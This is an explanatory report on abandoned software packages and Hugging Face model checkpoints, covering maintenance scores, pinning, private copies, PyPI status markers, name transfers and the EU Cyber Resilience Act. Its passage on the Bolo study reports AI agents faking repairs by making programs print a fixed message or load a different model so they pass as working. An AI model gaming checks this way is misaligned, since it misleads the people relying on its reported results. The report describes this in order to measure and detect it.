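A weak score can still help a team decide what to examine first. In the invented example, a flagged package is eight times as likely as the average package to be hijacked. If a team can review only 20 of its 200 dependencies, it would do better to start with the flagged ones than to choose at random. This assumes that the score predicts takeovers at least somewhat, which nobody has shown.

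The order of reviews should also depend on how much damage a compromised package could do. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a meeting of government security specialists, describes Scorecard and similar tools as sources of heuristics and stresses the importance of considering how critical each component is. A package that handles passwords deserves a review even if its score is high, and a low score matters less for a package that only colours text on a developer's screen.

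Individual checks are usually more useful than the overall score. OpenSSF warns that Scorecard's checks produce false positives and false negatives, and that very different projects can get the same overall score. In a sample report on Scorecard's page, a test repository gets 7.9 out of 10 overall but only 1 for "Maintained". A developer worried about abandonment would miss this if they looked only at the overall score.

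A high score may also indicate that a package keeps its dependencies up to date. Zahan and Williams found that higher-scoring packages adopted ordinary new versions of their dependencies sooner, though the results for security fixes conflicted. This is a modest reason to prefer the higher-scoring of two packages that do the same job.

### Scores for checkpoints and datasets

Scorecard's "Maintained" formula would probably always give most checkpoints a score of 0. A model can't score above 0 until it is 90 days old, and by then the few commits that owners usually make soon after upload no longer count. Replies to questions would still raise the score, but most models probably have too few users for anyone to ask. An attentive owner could therefore get the same score as one who has abandoned the model.

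Automated commits could cause the opposite mistake. A model whose training program uploads weights every few days would score 10 even if nobody reads its discussion page. Later updates may not change the weights at all. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites research showing that weight changes become less common over a model's life relative to changes in its description and settings.

Measures that depend on teamwork, such as code review and the truck factor, don't transfer well to model repositories either, because most have a single owner. For flaws that allow code to run when a model is loaded, the file format is more informative than how actively the file is maintained. A neglected safetensors file is safer to load than a frequently updated pickle file.

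Researchers have built several maintenance measures for model hubs, but they tested them against things other than security failures. Castaño and colleagues found that the models in their high-maintenance group were larger and had descriptions about twice as long as those in the low-maintenance group. The comparison did not include security problems, so it shows only that signs of care tend to occur together.

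*Learning From the Best* used 31 features of model repositories to predict downloads and likes, which it describes as imperfect measures of a model's value. Its results could help an owner attract users, but a feature that predicts popularity doesn't necessarily make a model safer or its owner more likely to respond.

The closest measure to a health score is how completely a model's origins and components are documented. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated an AI bill of materials, a structured list of what a model contains and where it came from, for Hugging Face repositories. The 97,940 valid records averaged 54.31 out of 100 for completeness. Information from the models' descriptions was the least complete, averaging 19.51%.

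The study compared the overall score with its parts and found a correlation of 0.888 with the completeness of the descriptions, partly because the overall score includes completeness. More complete descriptions would help users find out which base model a checkpoint came from, but an owner can fill in every field on the day of upload and never update the model again.

No health score for checkpoints seems to have been tested against security outcomes. Takeovers would be especially hard to test, because the documented cases of reused account names on Hugging Face are demonstrations. Repairs would be more practical to study first. Researchers could take the 16,977 models that a security company had flagged by January 2026 and record which owners had answered a question in the previous year. A year later, they could check whether those owners had replaced more of their flagged files than the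 other owners had.

Datasets made of links decay mainly because the linked content disappears, which commit activity doesn't measure. Someone can correct the description every month while the linked pictures disappear, and a list with no commits for years may still be mostly intact. The share of links that still return the original content is a direct measure, but estimating it requires downloading a sample.

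## What users, registries and hubs can do

Maintenance scores give so little warning that many users discover an abandoned dependency only after its owner has gone. They then have five main choices, some of which they can combine. One is to patch a fork, a copy of the source code that someone develops separately.

| Choice | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it and pin it | An update or a takeover changes what the program loads | Known flaws stay, and the download fails if the files disappear |
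| Keep a private copy | The original disappears or changes hands | Known flaws stay, and nobody outside will repair the copy |
| Patch a fork | Known flaws and incompatibilities, once somebody fixes them | The user has to maintain the code |
| Replace it | Nobody is there to fix new problems | The replacement behaves differently and may be abandoned too |
| Help a new maintainer adopt it | The same, for everyone who uses it | The newcomer may lose interest or be malicious |

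### Pinning to one commit

Model repositories on Hugging Face use Git, which computes each commit's identifier from the files and their history, so it is practically impossible to change a file and keep the same identifier.

Suppose a cookery school publishes a classifier that detects nuts in recipes, and a program pins the commit from March. If the school uploads new weights in June, the program still loads the March version. If the school deletes its account and a stranger recreates the model under the old name, the program stops with an error instead of loading the stranger's model, because the new repository doesn't contain the March commit. The program also stops if the school deletes the model and nobody takes the name, so pinning alone can't keep it running.

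Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning to a commit but don't report testing this against their own takeovers. It should work if the developer pins everything the program loads, including an adapter's base model and any custom code from another repository. Pinning to a branch or tag is not enough, because the repository's owner can point it to different files.

Pinning a dependency to one version also keeps that version's known flaws in place. On PyPI, an owner can "yank" a faulty release so that installers skip it, but PyPI warns that a program pinned to that exact version still gets it. Mens and Decan cite a study of npm in which maintainers fixed flaws soon after they were discovered, but many dependent packages took a long time to adopt the fixes, mainly because of strict version limits and unmaintained packages.

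Pinning a truly abandoned package has little downside because there are no new versions to miss, and the pin protects the program if somebody takes over the name and publishes a malicious version. If developers also pin maintained packages, they can miss fixes. They can reduce this risk by updating those pins regularly and testing the result.

Users can also ignore very recent releases. *What's new in pip 26.0*, by pip developer ichard26 (2026), describes a setting that limits pip to packages uploaded before a chosen date. With a date one week in the past, pip would have skipped the malicious LiteLLM release, which was on PyPI for less than a day. The same setting would not have fully protected users of ctx, whose malicious versions stayed up for ten days. Security fixes would also arrive a week late.

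### Private copies

A private copy of a dependency keeps a program running after the original disappears, but the user has to make the copy before that happens. Saraf and Balassiano recommend making one for sensitive or production systems, after a security scan. They also advise searching a company's code, including default settings and comments, for model names that a stranger could register.

Copying a package or model doesn't repair it, and security tools may not recognise the copy. Mens and Decan cite evidence that vulnerability databases had not flagged some disguised copies of vulnerable components in the Java registry Maven Central. A company that stores a package or model under its own name could similarly miss a warning about the original, so it should record the original name, the commit and the hash of each file.

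### Forks, replacements and new maintainers

*Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software* (Miller, 2026), a dissertation draft, describes interviews with 33 developers whose projects had depended on abandoned packages. The most common solution was to switch to a better-maintained alternative. Some developers found one with nearly the same functions and had to change only the import line, while one team expected to rewrite large parts of its project.

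None of the 33 developers reported a security flaw linked to an abandoned dependency, although some worried about one. The problems they encountered were mostly incompatibilities and missing features. One team couldn't move its product from Python 2 to Python 3 until it had replaced a core library. The group is too small to rule out security problems, but their experience suggests that replacing an abandoned dependency often solves a compatibility problem first.

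Tools can help users find a replacement for an abandoned package. Mens and Decan cite one for npm whose suggestions were 96% accurate in an evaluation, and 67% of the developers surveyed said they would consider using the suggestions. These results are good evidence that the suggestions were suitable, but they don't show whether developers acted on them. Replacing a model checkpoint takes more testing than replacing a package, because two models built for the same task will give different answers.

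Forking was also common in Miller's interviews, but most forks were for the developer's own use, and only one interviewee described advertising a fork to others. Miller illustrates the wasted effort with five developers who each spend a day moving away from the same package, for a total of five days. If one of them spends two days moving and writing a guide, and the other four then need half a day each, the total falls to four days. But the guide's author spends an extra day, so each developer has a reason to wait for someone else to write it.

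Some interviewees offered to maintain the package themselves, but owners sometimes took several months to answer or never did. One owner had publicly asked for a new maintainer and then stopped responding. Mens and Decan recommend community package maintenance organisations, in which volunteers look after abandoned packages, but give no figures on how well these groups work. The Farama Foundation's work on Gym and Gymnasium shows that a takeover by outsiders can succeed.

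Miller warns that AI-generated contributions could make it harder to find new maintainers. By late 2025, fewer than 5% of security reports to the bug-bounty programme of curl, a widely used networking tool, were legitimate, and its maintainer shut the programme down. Other projects have stopped accepting code from outsiders, losing one of the main ways projects find new maintainers.

### A decision about an orphaned classifier

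Suppose a recipe website uses the nut classifier to warn people with allergies. A new server fails to start because the classifier's page returns a 404, and the classifier owner's account no longer exists. The older servers still work because they have local copies of the classifier.

The team first stops every server from requesting the old name, in case a stranger registers it. It then copies the files from a working server to its own storage and compares their hashes with those of the files on the other servers. A mismatch would mean that some servers had been using a different version. If the weights are in a pickle file, the team converts them to safetensors on an isolated machine. It also saves the licence, the model's description and the exact library versions.

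Next, the team tests the copy. The copy labels 940 of the 1,000 old test recipes correctly, the same number as before, so it works. But on 500 recent recipes, it labels only 440 correctly, and 25 of its 60 mistakes are recipes with nuts that it labels as safe. Neither a pin nor a private copy can fix these mistakes.

The team could train the old classifier further, but it would then have to maintain a model whose training data it has never seen. Looking for a new maintainer won't help either, because nobody can reach the owner. The team therefore decides to replace the classifier within a month. Until then, it uses the private copy and adds a simple check that also flags any recipe that lists a nut by name. Before switching, it runs the replacement on both sets of recipes and compares the answers one by one.

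If the classifier had done as well on the recent recipes as on the old ones, waiting might have been reasonable. Miller suggests estimating the cost of abandonment like this:

expected cost = probability that abandonment causes a problem × effort needed to respond

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the team will have to replace the classifier next year, and that doing so in a hurry would take 30 days. The expected work is six days, less than the 15 days that a planned replacement would take now. The team could also spend three days rearranging its program so that only one small part deals with the classifier. If this cut the emergency work to ten days, the expected work would fall from six days to two, so three days of preparation would save four on average.

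The formula counts only the developers' time, so it would give the same result for a classifier that sorts recipes by cuisine, where a mistake can't make anyone ill.

### Status markers on PyPI

Registries can help users notice abandonment earlier, and the npm study found that projects remove an abandoned package faster when its owner has announced the end of maintenance. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* sets out the current version of PEP 792, the standard for such announcements in Python. Besides the default, "active", it defines three statuses:

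- **Archived:** the project expects no more updates. The registry refuses new uploads but keeps the existing files available.
- **Quarantined:** the project is generally unsafe, for example because it contains malware. The registry blocks both uploads and downloads.
- **Deprecated:** the project is obsolete and may have a successor, but its owner can still upload new versions.

PyPI introduced archiving in January 2025 and let owners unarchive their projects at any time (PyPI, 2025). Archiving should therefore stop an attacker who has stolen only an upload key, but not one who controls the owner's account, who could unarchive the project.

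The markers work only if users see them, and the standard makes warnings optional for installers. The installer uv has an audit command that can report these statuses, but the code in Docs.rs' *uv 0.11.12*, from May 2026, still describes the command as experimental.

Users also need to know what to do next. On the PyPI page for the archived project *uv-secure*, for example, the owner recommends uv's audit command and names two alternatives. The standard lets registries publish this kind of explanation in a form that installers can read, but PyPI did not do so when it launched the markers in August 2025. It also did not yet support "deprecated", the status that best fits a project with a successor.

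PyPI's announcements include no figures on whether users respond to the markers. Experience with npm suggests warnings have a limited effect. npm warns people who install a deprecated release, but a study cited by Mens and Decan found that 27% of packages with dependencies relied directly on at least one such release. Some of these packages may only have needed to update to a newer release, because package owners can deprecate a single faulty release as well as a whole package.

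### Transferring an abandoned name

PyPI's *Name Retention*, in a copy from May 2026, contains the current rules from PEP 541. The test for abandonment is unchanged, including the twelve months without a release. A volunteer who wants to continue the project must also show:

- their own failed attempts to contact the owner
- improvements they have made in their own fork
- why publishing the fork under a different name would not be good enough

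The rules are stricter for someone who wants the name for a different project. That project must already exist and be notable, and download figures must indicate that nobody uses the old package. These conditions protect existing users from receiving unrelated software. PyPI never transfers a name against the wishes of an owner it can reach, and it doesn't remove packages just because they are abandoned.

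When a PyPI project changes owners, its old releases stay available unless the new owner deletes them, according to a forum reply in *The fate of artifacts after a PEP 541 transfer?* A program pinned to an old version will therefore usually keep installing, but a private copy of that version is safer.

PyPI's first support specialist, Maria (2026), reports in *Dispatch from PyPI Land* that the backlog of transfer requests was sixteen months in mid-2024. By December 2025 it was gone, and the average first response took a week. Staff resolved about 500 requests in 2025, but Maria doesn't say how many led to a transfer or how the new owners did afterwards. Staff also resolved 2,221 requests from people who had lost access to their accounts, some of whom may have been maintainers who could then publish again without a transfer.

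PyPI's rules on abandoned projects don't cover every case. In *A case PEP 541 does not seem to cover*, a developer describes a PyPI project whose only owner had died. The developer could upload new versions and did so regularly, so the project did not count as abandoned, but nobody could manage its permissions. The owner's personal domain had expired and was up for auction, which created the kind of takeover risk that PyPI's domain checks address. Someone replied that PyPI decides such cases individually. Projects can avoid the problem by joining a PyPI organisation with several owners.

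### No route for a single security fix

None of these rules helps a volunteer who has one security fix and doesn't want to run the project. Under PyPI's policy, an unreleased bug fix is no reason to transfer an active project's name, even if the owner has merged the fix and promised to release it.

Suppose the owner of a recipe library publishes version 1.4 in January and then disappears. In September, a volunteer finds a serious flaw and writes a fix. Because the last release is only eight months old, the project still counts as active, and nobody can claim it for at least another four months. Even then, the volunteer has to offer to continue it. In the meantime, the volunteer can publish the fix under a new name, but everyone who uses the library has to find it and switch.

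A registry could instead let a trusted group publish version 1.4.1 with only the fix, while the absent owner keeps the name. Linux distributions already do something similar when they patch their own copies of packages. But someone would have to judge whether each fix is correct, and a bad one would reach every user who accepts updates. The registry would also need to keep attackers from gaining this power, since they could use it on any abandoned package. Akrites, the Linux Foundation's planned maintainer of last resort, would need this kind of permission to release fixes under the original names.

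### AI agents that repair models

An absent owner matters less when the fault is in the code that runs a checkpoint, because users can fix that code themselves. In *Bolo*, Li and colleagues had AI agents repair such code for popular models on Hugging Face. After the researchers installed missing packages, 88% of models ran on average. For the others, an agent read the error messages and the model's description and edited the code. If that failed, an agent wrote new code from scratch. These two steps raised the average to 97.3%.

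Some of the repairs were fake. A program can run without an error if it ignores the input and prints a fixed message, or if it loads a different model. The researchers built an automatic check that traces whether a program loads the right model, runs it on the input and uses the result in its answer. The check flagged 91 of 481 repaired programs, and removing them lowered the average to 95.6%. A human expert found that 24 of the 91 were valid, leaving 67 fakes, or 14% of the 481, and found only one more fake among 91 programs that had passed the check. The true average is therefore probably slightly above 95.6%.

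The agents also worked on 1,353 popular models that the standard code doesn't cover. They got 97.3% of these running, at a total cost of $37.26, or less than three cents per model. Excluding the flagged programs lowers the share to 88.5%, but adding back the ones the expert judged valid would raise it to about 92%.

Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether the repaired models give correct answers. A nut classifier could pass every check and still miss half the nuts, either because the repair prepares the text wrongly or because the model was already inaccurate. The repaired models are in Bolo's own collection, so people who download a model from its original page don't get the repairs.

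### Warnings about the packages that matter

A developer with hundreds of dependencies may ignore a tool that reports every abandoned one. Miller therefore built Abandabot-Predict, which uses a language model to predict whether losing a given package would matter to a given JavaScript project. It doesn't detect abandonment. The tool reads the descriptions of the project and the package, along with the code that uses the package. It rates how important the package's function is, how deeply the project relies on it, how easy it would be to replace, and how likely outside changes are to break it.

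In a survey, 124 developers judged 372 dependencies of their own projects before seeing the tool's reasoning. Measured against these judgements, the tool had a macro-F1 of 0.682, which is the average of its F1 scores for "matters" and "doesn't matter". Random guessing would score about 0.5. After the developers read the tool's reasoning, the score rose to 0.840. Miller treats the two figures as lower and upper limits, because people tend to agree with an explanation they have just read.

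These results suggest the tool could reduce unnecessary warnings, but they measure agreement with developers' opinions about a hypothetical event. The survey did not test whether the tool predicts which abandoned packages later cause problems, or whether its users respond sooner.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Companies that sell products containing software will soon have a legal reason to deal with abandoned components. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to take due care when they build other people's components, including free open-source ones, into a product. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component will have to tell its maintainer and deal with the flaw in its own product. If the manufacturer writes a fix, it will have to share the fix with the maintainer.

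The Act requires manufacturers to handle flaws, including those in abandoned components, throughout a product's support period, which is normally at least five years. A manufacturer that pins an abandoned library with a serious known flaw would therefore still have to patch it, replace it or otherwise remove the danger. Volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity don't have these duties.

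Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers must, from 11 September 2026, report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. It is too early to tell whether companies will respond by repairing abandoned components for everyone or only in their own products.
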